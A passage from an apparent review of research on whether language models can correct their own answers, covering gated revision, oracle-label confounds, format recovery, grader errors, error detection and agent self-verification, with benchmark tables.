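If review helps with some questions and hurts with others, a system could try to review only the answers that are likely to benefit. Zhang trained small statistical models, called *gates*, to make this choice. A gate keeps the first response or sends it for revision based on features such as its length, whether its format is valid and how much probability the model gave to its words. The gate runs before the second call to the model, so the system makes that call only for answers the gate sends for revision.

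For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while gated revision raised it to 86.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, revising every answer raised accuracy by 25.5 points, and the gate added only 0.6 more. Comparing gated revision only with Llama's first answers would wrongly attribute the whole gain to the gate.

A gate can also block useful revisions. Qwen3-Coder-30B made a large gain on Corr2Cause without the gate, but with it, accuracy stayed at the original 56.1%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached 77.8% on the same task when it revised every answer, but only 71.3% with the gate.

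Zhang therefore also selected one of three policies for each combination of model and task: never revise, always revise or use the gate. The selected policy matched or beat the first answers in 72 of the 82 settings. Compared with always revising, the typical saving was over half of the tokens on BoolQ, where Zhang usually selected the gate, and 2% on Corr2Cause.

Zhang calls these results exploratory. The surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on data separate from the data used to design and tune it. If the data overlapped, the gates would look better than they are. Training a gate also requires questions with known answers, and nobody has shown that any of Zhang's gates works on a task it wasn't trained for.

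### Tests on models released since mid-2026

Most of the models above are small or more than a year old. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra, on technical design problems. In each problem, a simulator recommends one of four ways to organise a service that runs language models, and the model being tested must decide which is best. The researchers introduced a flaw into the simulator that makes its recommendation wrong in half of the problems. In the rest, the flaw changes some predictions but the recommended design is still the best.

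Each model worked through 58 problems three times, making 174 choices. A model that always trusted the simulator would score 50%. After each initial choice, a second message asked the model to review it and name any flaw that mattered. The message contained no new evidence, but the model could open files it had skipped earlier.

| Model | Right at first | Right after review | Errors corrected | New errors |
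|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.9% | 95.4% | 14 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78.7% | 86.2% | 14 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 54.6% | 65.5% | 21 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.1% | 63.2% | 31 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.1% | 52.3% | 17 | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 58.6% | 66.7% | 23 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.0% | 63.2% | 20 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.0% | 49.4% | 0 | 1 |

Twelve of the thirteen models improved. Together they corrected 179 wrong choices and changed 50 right ones to wrong ones. These results are much better than those for most of Zhang's open-weight models, but not all of the improvement came from reconsidering an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the flawed part of the code in only 4% of its first turns, but had opened it in 80% of conversations by the end. Much of its gain may have come from reading evidence it had not read before.

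That explanation does not fit the two strongest models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had opened the flawed code in essentially every first turn, yet review still corrected 28 of their errors and introduced only two. In most of these corrections, the model accepted a sound recommendation it had first rejected because of the flaw. The extra computation and the hint that a flaw could matter may each have helped. Hwang and colleagues did not compare review with a second independent attempt, so the size of each effect is unknown.

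A more specific review prompt did better still in a smaller follow-up. It told the model to compare how the flaw affected each design, and not to drop or keep a recommendation merely because a flaw existed. In two batches of 120 conversations, the model made 97 right choices each time with this prompt, compared with 89 and 90 with the standard review. Unlike a general request to double-check, the prompt gave the model a method for deciding whether its doubts were important.

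Such doubts can cause harm when nothing is wrong. In a control condition with a sound simulator, Grok 4.7 made 18 errors, each time questioning correct cost figures and abandoning the right design.

### Why the results differ

The table uses published counts to compare several of these tests by recovery rate, harm rate and break-even accuracy, as defined earlier.

| Model and task | Right at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
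|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 73.7% | 0% | 100% | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 34% | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulator problems | 87.9% | 66.7% | 0.7% | 99% | +7.5 |

How often a model repairs its wrong answers and spoils its right ones can depend heavily on the type of task. On SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired nearly three quarters of its errors and spoiled none of its right answers. On multiple-choice BBEH, it repaired a fifth of its errors and spoiled more than a third of its right answers. Only the BBEH test used a separate critique step, but a difference this large probably comes mainly from the task. A SAT formula contains everything needed to check the answer, unlike a question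 about which film someone would enjoy.

Starting accuracy determines how much those rates matter. If Llama-3.1-70B had started at 79.5% on BoolQ, the same two rates would have produced a gain of about 2.8 points instead of a loss. This also helps explain a finding by Liu and Meng that seems to conflict with the other studies. In their tests, review avoided losses only when the harm rate was below 0.5%. Yet Mistral Large gained 30 points on SAT with a harm rate of about 6%, because it started with only a third of its answers right. A limit as strict as 0.5% makes sense for models that are already very accurate, but not as a general rule.

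Stronger models' errors may also be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compares older models on 500 difficult arithmetic problems. GPT-3.5, which was 66% accurate, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. However, DeepSeek made only about 30 errors and corrected about five, so the difference could easily be chance. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate of 66.7% also shows that an accurate model can correct most of its few errors, at least when the evidence it needs is available to it.

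Across the BBEH subtasks, starting accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain from review (0.05). The break-even formula still holds, but the two rates vary so much between subtasks that starting accuracy alone is a poor predictor of the gain.

Prompt wording mostly affects how often a model keeps or changes its answer. The SAT prompt and the improved prompt for the simulator problems gave the model a procedure that could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Zhang's switch prompts pushed the model to change its answers without giving it such a procedure, and the extra changes spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. The verify-first prompt kept the model from spoiling correct answers but led it to fix few additional wrong ones.

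Even with all three factors held constant, some models can gain much more from review than others. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra both started at 51.1% on the same simulator problems and received the same review prompt. Sol gained 12.1 percentage points. Terra gained 1.1 because it introduced almost as many errors as it corrected. A developer who switches models should measure the effect of review again, even if the task and prompt stay the same.

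## How much of a measured gain comes from correction?

Accuracy can rise after a review even if the model found no mistakes. The researchers may have told the model which answers were wrong, allowed it more attempts than the method it was compared with, or explained the task fully only in the second prompt. Grading can also favour the answers from before or after the review. Accuracy can fall for similar reasons, so researchers need controls before they can attribute either change to correction.

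### Stopping revision with oracle labels

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined why earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning tasks. Two of the earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used oracle labels to stop revision once the model's answer was correct. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of review with this stopping rule and then without it.

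The tests used arithmetic problems from GSM8K, multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, and questions from HotpotQA that require several facts. The models answered the HotpotQA questions from memory. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With oracle labels | Without labels, round 1 | Without labels, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
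| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose, but only with the labels. The labels protect right answers and also identify wrong ones, which on a multiple-choice test helps even a model that only guesses. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that picks at random among the options it has not yet tried would fix half of its errors within two rounds. Guessing this way would bring GPT-3.5 to 87.9%, close to its measured 89.7%, and GPT-4 to 91.0%, well above its measured 85.5%.

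Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, measured the two effects separately. Five models chose which of four explanations matched a given answer to a mathematics question. The researchers then told each model whether its choice was right, without revealing the correct explanation. A model that guessed among the three remaining explanations would correct 33.3% of its errors on average. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected only about 17%, GPT-4o 33.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and DeepSeek-R1 41.3%. All five kept at least 97% of their right choices. For the weaker models, much of the advantage of this feedback over ordinary self-review therefore came from keeping choices that were already right.

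The simplest control is to remove the labels and let the model decide when to stop. Researchers can still use labels to study how well a model repairs known errors, if they state that the result depends on labels and choose a suitable baseline. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports its oracle results separately and compares them with a majority vote over ten samples. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 21% at first, 31% with the vote and 67% after oracle-guided revision. The vote did not use the labels, so this comparison favours revision. Pass@k would be a fairer baseline because it also assumes a perfect checker.

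### Comparing several calls with one

Each round of the procedure that Huang and colleagues tested adds two calls, one for a critique and one for a new answer. Two rounds therefore use five calls, including the one for the first answer. Extra calls can raise accuracy without any correction, because a system can sample several independent answers and take the most common one, a method called *self-consistency*.

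Huang and colleagues tested multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. A single GPT-3.5 answer was right on 76.7% of GSM8K questions. Debate among three copies reached 83.2% after six responses and 83.0% after nine. That was slightly better than the 82.5% from a vote over three responses, which was the baseline in the original debate study. But voting did better than debate when both used the same number of responses, reaching 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine.

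The baseline should have the same budget as the correction method. Tokens or total cost measure that budget better than the number of calls, because a review call must also process the draft and any critique. Voting works only when a program can match answers with one another. For essays or code, Kamoi and colleagues suggest alternatives such as generating several candidates and using a verifier to select the best.

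### Explaining the task only in the review prompt

Some of the gain on SAT may have come from instructions that only the review prompt contained. Huang and colleagues found clearer evidence of this problem in Self-Refine's task of writing a text that includes a list of required words or concepts. Self-Refine's first prompt did not clearly say that the model had to use all of them, but the feedback step asked the model to identify the missing ones.

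With the original prompts, GPT-3.5 included 53.0% of the concepts in its first response and 61.1% after self-correction, which took seven calls. Huang and colleagues then added an instruction to include "\*ALL\*" of the concepts to the first prompt. Coverage rose to 81.8% in a single call and fell to 75.1% after self-correction, so the apparent benefit of revision had come from the lack of that instruction in the original prompt.

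Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems in other studies. Some of Self-Refine's prompts for the initial answer contained examples with the wrong target labels, while its revision prompts described the task correctly. Studies of harmful text often included the request for harmless language only in the revision prompt.

The review prompt can also cause a loss. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0% after one round, depending on which of three review prompts Huang and colleagues used. In another test, Tao and colleagues had models estimate the star rating that accompanied a film review, then asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. All five models became less accurate. When a neutral prompt asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, the models made far fewer revisions. They lost less accuracy but still lost some, so the original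 wording had caused only part of the loss.

To control for these effects, researchers should put the full task description in the first prompt and work as hard on that prompt as on the review prompt. Testing several review prompts also shows whether a gain or loss depends on the wording of one prompt.

### A checklist for fair designs

The controls a study needs depend on what it claims. Kamoi and colleagues separate three claims that earlier studies often confused, and list the requirements for each in a checklist. The table summarizes the main requirements.

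| Claim | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| A model can correct its own best answers unaided | The same model and information in both rounds, a strong first prompt, no oracle labels |
| A model can correct its own best answers with outside help | A strong first prompt, no oracle labels, and use of the same tools, knowledge and training for the first answer as far as possible |
| Correction gives better final answers than other methods | No oracle labels, and strong baselines with comparable computing costs |

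The checklist also recommends measuring the feedback directly, for instance by how often it detects an error. A study that reports only final accuracy can't show whether a revision failed because the critique was bad or because the model responded poorly to a good critique.

RARR, a 2023 system, writes a first draft without searching, then searches for evidence to correct it. Comparing it with other complete systems could show that RARR produces better final text, but not that revision improves the best available draft, because a search before writing might have prevented the same errors. Unlike a search, running code usually has to wait until the model has written a draft, because there is nothing to run before then.

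### Answers that become readable

The checklist mainly covers how a study produces its answers, but a gain can also come from how a program reads them. Many benchmarks use a program to find the final answer in the model's text, for example by looking for a number after a marker such as "####". If the model runs out of tokens before it writes the marker, or copies the placeholder "<answer>" instead of filling it in, the program counts the question as wrong. A review gives the model another chance to write the answer in the expected form.

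Chen, Qu and Wang, in *The Calibration Floor*, separate this effect from changes to the answers themselves. Their identity, written here with the loss as a positive number, is

change in accuracy = content change + format recovery − format loss.

Each term is a share of all questions:

- *Content change* covers questions where both answers are readable. It is the share that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong.
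- *Format recovery* is the share where the first answer was unreadable and the revised one is readable and right.
- *Format loss* is the share where the first answer was right and the revised one is unreadable.

Questions with two unreadable answers add nothing, because both count as wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the program finds 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 it can't read. In 12 of the unreadable cases, the model had worked out the right number but reached the token limit before writing the marker. During the review, the model writes those 12 answers with the marker but leaves it out of one answer that was right before. Nothing else changes. Accuracy rises from 60% to 71%, and the transition table shows a recovery rate of 12 / 40 = 30%. The content change is zero, because the whole gain is 12 points of format recovery minus 1 point of format loss.

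Chen, Qu and Wang applied the identity to 29 combinations of model and task, using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Qwen3.5-9B had the largest gain, 14.5 points on the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, but its content change was only 0.8 points. Format repair could also hide part of a loss in content. On science questions from the ARC benchmark, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model lost 2.3 points overall, but its content change was −5.3 points.

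The prompt format could determine whether review appeared to help. With prompts that often led to cut-off answers, the 2-billion-parameter model lost 5.3 points on MMLU after review. With clearer prompts and larger token limits, it gained 8.0 points. The content change shifted much less, from about +0.4 to −2.3 points.

On TriviaQA, which asks short factual questions, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 3.3 points, and 3.0 of those points came from better answer content.

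#### Reading the answer again from frozen reasoning

The identity alone can't show that a newly readable answer was already present in the first response, because the model might have changed its answer in the same revision that fixed the format. To test this, Chen, Qu and Wang kept the text of both responses fixed and added a short phrase asking for the final answer. They then restricted the model's next tokens to valid option letters or to the characters of a number. This made every answer readable and prevented the model from writing new reasoning. If a gain came mainly from format, it should shrink towards the content change when measured this way.

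For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, which closed 67% of the gap between the total change and the content change. Across the six listed combinations in which at least 8% of first answers were unreadable, the share of the gap closed ranged from 55% to 85%, with a median of 71%. However, the paper's abstract gives that median for 14 combinations, and its main text gives it for eight.

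Chen, Qu and Wang don't claim that format explains the whole gain. On MMLU, about 5 points remained for both the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models. The content change may miss real corrections among answers that were unreadable at first, or the added phrase may have prompted the model to work out a few new answers. Questions with two readable answers are also a selected group, because the revision helps determine which questions qualify. The researchers had not formally preregistered the study, and they added a limit on unreadable answers after inspecting early results.

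They also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Across five combinations of model and task, review raised accuracy by 8.0 to 27.5 points, and the content change was zero in every case. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, and four of the five combinations exceeded the 25% limit for the main analysis. Hy3 became unavailable during the test, so its MMLU run covered only 153 of the planned 200 questions and its mathematics run produced no data. The frozen-reasoning control did not cover either model, so some of their format recoveries could include real corrections.

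A study can guard against this problem by reporting the share of unreadable answers in each round, giving the model enough tokens to finish, or asking for the missing answer without asking it to review its work. When Chen, Qu and Wang had a 4-billion-parameter model continue its cut-off arithmetic responses from "Therefore, my final answer is", it gave the right answer in 63.5% of cases, compared with 19.2% after the full two-round review.

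### Errors by the grader

A grader can also misjudge an answer it can read easily. It may reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2", or accept a wrong answer that sounds convincing. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) compared answer checkers on four benchmarks that give the checker a question, a reference answer and a model's response. The table gives each checker's average accuracy.

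| Checker | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact text match | 57.4% |
| Math-Verify, a library of coded rules | 65.8% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained to check answers | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with the benchmarks' own prompts | 91.0% |
| AutoVerifier, which adds coded rules to GPT-5.4-Mini | 93.1% |

Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of AutoVerifier's remaining disagreements with the benchmarks and traced 53 to faulty labels or ambiguity, so its real error rate is probably well below 7%. Error rates also depend on the answers being checked. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model's correctness labels matched human labels on 97.5% of 3,212 samples.

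Many graders make one kind of mistake far more often than the other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while model-based checkers tend to err by accepting wrong ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) describes an exception, a model that graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed with people 88.3% of the time. Of all the answers, it rejected 10.8% that people judged right and accepted 0.9% that people judged wrong. GPT-4o therefore scored 62.1% when graded by the model and 72.0% when graded by people.

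Incomplete reference answers can produce the same bias. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, of 624 answers, 66 were graded too strictly and five too leniently. Most of the overly strict grades occurred where the list of accepted answers was incomplete.

#### How a small grading error can hide a gain

A grader that is equally strict in both rounds does little to distort a comparison between them. When Chen, Qu and Wang regraded mathematics answers with algebra software, about 28% of the answers in the content analysis went from being marked wrong to being marked right, but the content change stayed the same to three decimal places. That was an easy test, though, because the models had revised fewer than 1% of these answers.

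A grader can distort the measured gain if its error rate differs between rounds. Suppose review raises true accuracy from 70% to 73%, and the grader never accepts a wrong answer but sometimes rejects a right one. Measured accuracy is then true accuracy multiplied by the share of right answers that the grader accepts.

| Right answers the grader rejects | Measured before review | Measured after review | Measured change |
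|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in both rounds | 66.50% | 69.35% | +2.85 points |
| 5% after review only | 70.00% | 69.35% | −0.65 points |
| 5% before review only | 66.50% | 73.00% | +6.50 points |

In the second row, a real gain of 3 points appears as a small loss. A grading error rate of about 4.1% after review would reduce the measured gain to zero, since 3 / 73 = 0.041. In the third row, the measured gain is more than double the real one. Even if review had changed nothing, the same grading error before review would have produced an apparent gain of 3.5 points.

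Such differences can arise because review often changes how an answer looks. A revised answer may include more explanation, a different unit or a caveat. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, most often because the grader mishandled language, formatting or notation. A larger benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because McNemar's test can't distinguish a consistent grading error from a real change.

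Random grading errors cause a different problem if a model grades every answer afresh in each round. Suppose 700 right answers stay the same and the grader rejects 5% of right answers at random each time. About 33 will appear to go from wrong to right, and another 33 from right to wrong. The net effect is zero, but the recovery rate and the harm rate will both look too high. Researchers can prevent this by grading identical answers once and using the same verdict for both rounds.

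For answers that did change, people can check a sample from before review and a sample from after, without knowing which is which. This gives a separate estimate of the grader's error rate for each round. Each sample must include both answers the grader accepted and answers it rejected, because checking only one group would reveal only one kind of mistake.

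## Can models detect their own errors?

To correct itself, a model must notice that an answer is wrong and then produce a better one. Final accuracy alone can't show which step failed.

### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, measured how well models find errors and how well they correct them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as they change places. For four of the five kinds, people without special expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly.

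Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, but it gave the right location only 52.9% of the time even with its most successful prompt, which asked about each step separately. More detailed checking also led to more false alarms in solutions without a mistake, perhaps because each extra question gave the model another chance to report one.

Tyen and colleagues tested repair using error locations that people had marked. They kept PaLM 2's steps up to the first error, had the model regenerate the faulty step until the text changed, and let it finish the solution from there. The prompt never mentioned an error. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers. It also made 0% to 11% of the right answers wrong, because a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer. Restarting from a random step corrected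 only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers, so knowing the error's location helped much more than retrying alone.

Even so, on every task, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The marked location is also a kind of oracle label, and a deployed system would have to find it some other way. In a simulation, restarting began to help on most tasks once the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time. A small model trained to find errors got the location right only 6% to 38% of the time.

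*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models also could not reliably locate errors in mathematics solutions, even when given a correct reference solution.

A model can fix an error without noticing it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% of its wrong arithmetic solutions as wrong but corrected 29.1%, presumably by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% but corrected only 26.8%. These detection rates cover only wrong solutions, so a model that labelled every solution wrong would score 100%.

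In the same experiment, each model received its own guess about where the error was. The correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude, while DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight out of 30. These results are compatible with the PaLM 2 result, because people had supplied the error location there, whereas a model's wrong guess can lead it to revise a step that was correct.

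### The same error under a different author

A model might miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to give the right answer, or because it fails to check text that it wrote itself, even though it could recognise the error. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. When the error was in the model's reply, the model continued from it as if it had written the error itself.

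The *self-correction blind spot* compares how often the model still reaches the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

For example, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 answered trivial questions correctly 90.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 46.2% of the time when it was in the model's own response. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 1 − 46.2 / 90.6, or 49%.

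On average, 14 open-weight models without special reasoning training recovered from a planted error 64.5% less often when it appeared in their own reply than when it appeared elsewhere. Some of the questions were as simple as 1 + 1, so lack of knowledge can't explain the whole difference.

The effect was much smaller for mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these mistakes into the user's message, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could therefore have caught at least that share in their own text. The rest may be errors they can't recognise no matter where they appear.

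Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above its 84.3% with reasoning on. Every reply in this test contained an error, so the test did not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

#### Changing only the role label

Moving an error into the user's message also changes its position in the conversation, and the model starts a new reply after it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) examined the label more closely. They planted a false claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check that reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory in a system message. They counted how often the model explicitly identified the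 claim as wrong.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B on 30 arithmetic problems.

| Where the false claim appeared | Model explicitly rejected it |
|---|---|
| Only in the model's own reasoning | 16.7% |
| Only in its reasoning, with a warning that earlier thoughts may contain errors | 3.3% |
| Repeated inside neutral tags with no role label | 40.0% |
| Repeated as a user message | 43.3% |
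| Repeated as a tool's output | 43.3% |
| Repeated as a stored memory | 70.0% |

Part of the increase came from singling out the claim, since neutral tags alone added 23 points. The memory label added another 30. In a separate control, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points.

In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, covering nine models and three types of task, at least one new label produced a significant increase in the rate. The largest increase in each of those 10 ranged from 23 to 93 points. The other two combinations already had high rates without relabelling.

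These effects are large, but they are on a narrow measure. The new labels did not significantly change the accuracy of the final answers, because the models often worked out the right value without mentioning the false one. Chen and colleagues also selected problems on which the model had initially left the planted error uncorrected, and each combination covered at most 30 of them. To use the method, a developer would first have to know which claim to repeat.

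Relabelling a claim can also backfire if the prompt instructs the model to trust it. When the researchers planted false claims in problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, the model adopted a claim labelled as memory only 3.3% of the time. Adding one sentence that told it to treat the memory as true raised this to 70%.

### Repairs within a single reply

Models do sometimes correct their own text without being prompted. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A different model then inserted an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued from the altered text.

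When its reasoning was altered, DeepSeek R1 solved 89.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 96.4% without the alteration. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the three models with fewer than 30 billion parameters fell to between 9% and 12%. In one case, the altered text gave an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay. Llama calculated with that figure, then corrected it to the 1.2 given in the problem and restarted the calculation.

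These results mostly fit the blind-spot experiments. R1 is a reasoning model, and Tsui found little or no blind spot in most such models. Llama 3.3 70B had a blind spot of 69% on GSM8K problems, which is large, but a model with a blind spot of that size could still correct many errors.

The tests also differed in how much work remained after the error. Silver and colleagues interrupted solutions near the beginning, so the model had to return to the problem for the next step and could detect the conflict. In the simplest blind-spot questions, the wrong answer was already complete, so the model could stop there. Inserted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones, because they often contradict a number in the question or the model's own earlier steps.

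### Wavering on yes/no questions

Asking a model to reconsider can make it change its answer even if it has not detected an error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, asked nine models 3,270 yes/no questions from BoolQ and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." All nine models were less accurate after the follow-up.

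On a yes/no question, changing a wrong answer normally makes it right, so the recovery rate shows how often a model changed its wrong answers, and the harm rate shows how often it changed its right ones. The table gives both rates for five of the models, with recovery rates calculated from the published accuracies and harm rates.

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed |
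|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 23% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 29% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 78.2% | 69.0% | 60% | 28.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 52% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 67% | 58.8% |

If the models had changed answers at random, the last two columns would match. All five changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, though Llama's was slight. GPT-4o was more selective, but it started at 84% accuracy, above its break-even point of about 72%, so its changes still introduced more errors than they fixed.

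When the question was repeated over ten rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times. In a test that tracked how strongly Llama 3 8B favoured each answer as it processed the text, "Are you sure?" had almost the same effect as "You are wrong." For a model like this, a neutral request to check may work as a hint that the answer is false.

### Having a right answer and picking it

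A model that can't reliably judge one answer will also have trouble choosing among several. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested this on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Each model produced eight solutions per problem and then picked one itself.

GPT-5.4-mini had at least one right answer among its eight for 54.7% of the problems (its pass@8), but it picked a right answer for only 41.9%. It found a right answer to 47 problems and then chose a wrong one for 11 of them. Its choices captured 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt succeeded about 35% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash captured 43%. Majority voting also fell short of perfect selection.

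Jain also had other models make the choice. An outside model did 3.5 points better than self-selection when it was stronger than the model that wrote the solutions, and 2.3 points worse when it was weaker. On 86 problems, these differences amount to three and two problems, so they are weak evidence that a checker must be at least as capable as the model it checks. Jain concludes that the gap grows as models get better at solving problems, but this is based on a comparison of two models.

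### Agents that test their own work

In these mathematics tests, the models could rely only on their own reasoning. An agent with command-line access can run its program and see the result. In one task, an agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start. When it tested the script with an address that included a port number, an error message showed that the script had read part of the address as the database's name. The agent then replaced the faulty code.

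In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often such checks work. They ran ten models as agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Language models read the logs to find when each agent first had a complete solution and to classify the result of the check that followed. To determine whether the solution was correct when the agent checked it, the researchers repeated the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests.

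The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time but detected only 61.4% of the wrong solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but when a check passed, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time.

The published rates imply that only about 31% of first solutions were right, which is partly why a passed check was such weak evidence. The table shows what happens to 100 solutions at these rates, leaving out the few checks with no clear result.

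| First solution | Check reported an error | Check passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 42 | 27 | 69 |
| Right | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Of the 55 solutions that passed, 28 were right. If 80 of the 100 solutions had been right, then with the same error rates, about 90% of those that passed would be right. How much to trust an agent's "all tests passed" therefore depends on how often the agent succeeds on that kind of task, as well as on how good its tests are.

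The agents repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected, with rates ranging from 24% to 76% across models. Based on the average detection and repair rates, they caught and fixed about 30% of their wrong first solutions. In the earlier word-count experiment, some models also failed to fix a text even with exact feedback.

Despite these failures, accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the end of the run, with gains of 14.6 to 36.5 points for individual models. Not all of this gain is correction in the usual sense, because the first complete solution is the earliest version that the official tests could score, and an agent may have planned to keep working on it anyway. Luo and colleagues also didn't compare the gain with that from starting over.

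### Better checks with the same model

Many tasks have no test that an agent can run. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied work of this kind, such as reports and spreadsheets that draw on many source files. Either Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.8 made ten attempts at each task and then checked them itself. It could open the source files and run calculations but had no reference answers or grading criteria.

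VeriHarness divides the checking into separate conversations with the model. In one, the model investigates claims on which the attempts disagree. In another, it looks for errors in claims that all the attempts share. In a third, it reviews both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and lists the changes that the evidence supports.

Suppose three attempts to report a company's revenue all give the amount in dollars. Two use the figure of 100 million from a draft report, and one uses 120 million from the final report. A first check shows that the final report replaced the draft. Opening the source in a second check shows that the currency is euros. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong amount and the wrong currency.

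Opus 4.8 often repeated the same error across attempts. On a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, when all ten of its attempts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts gave different values, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

The next table compares average scores across five benchmarks. Apart from the single attempt, every method started from the same ten attempts.

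| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Best selection without source files | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| Selection with source files and tools only | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Selection with VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Revision with source files and tools only | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| Revision with VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |
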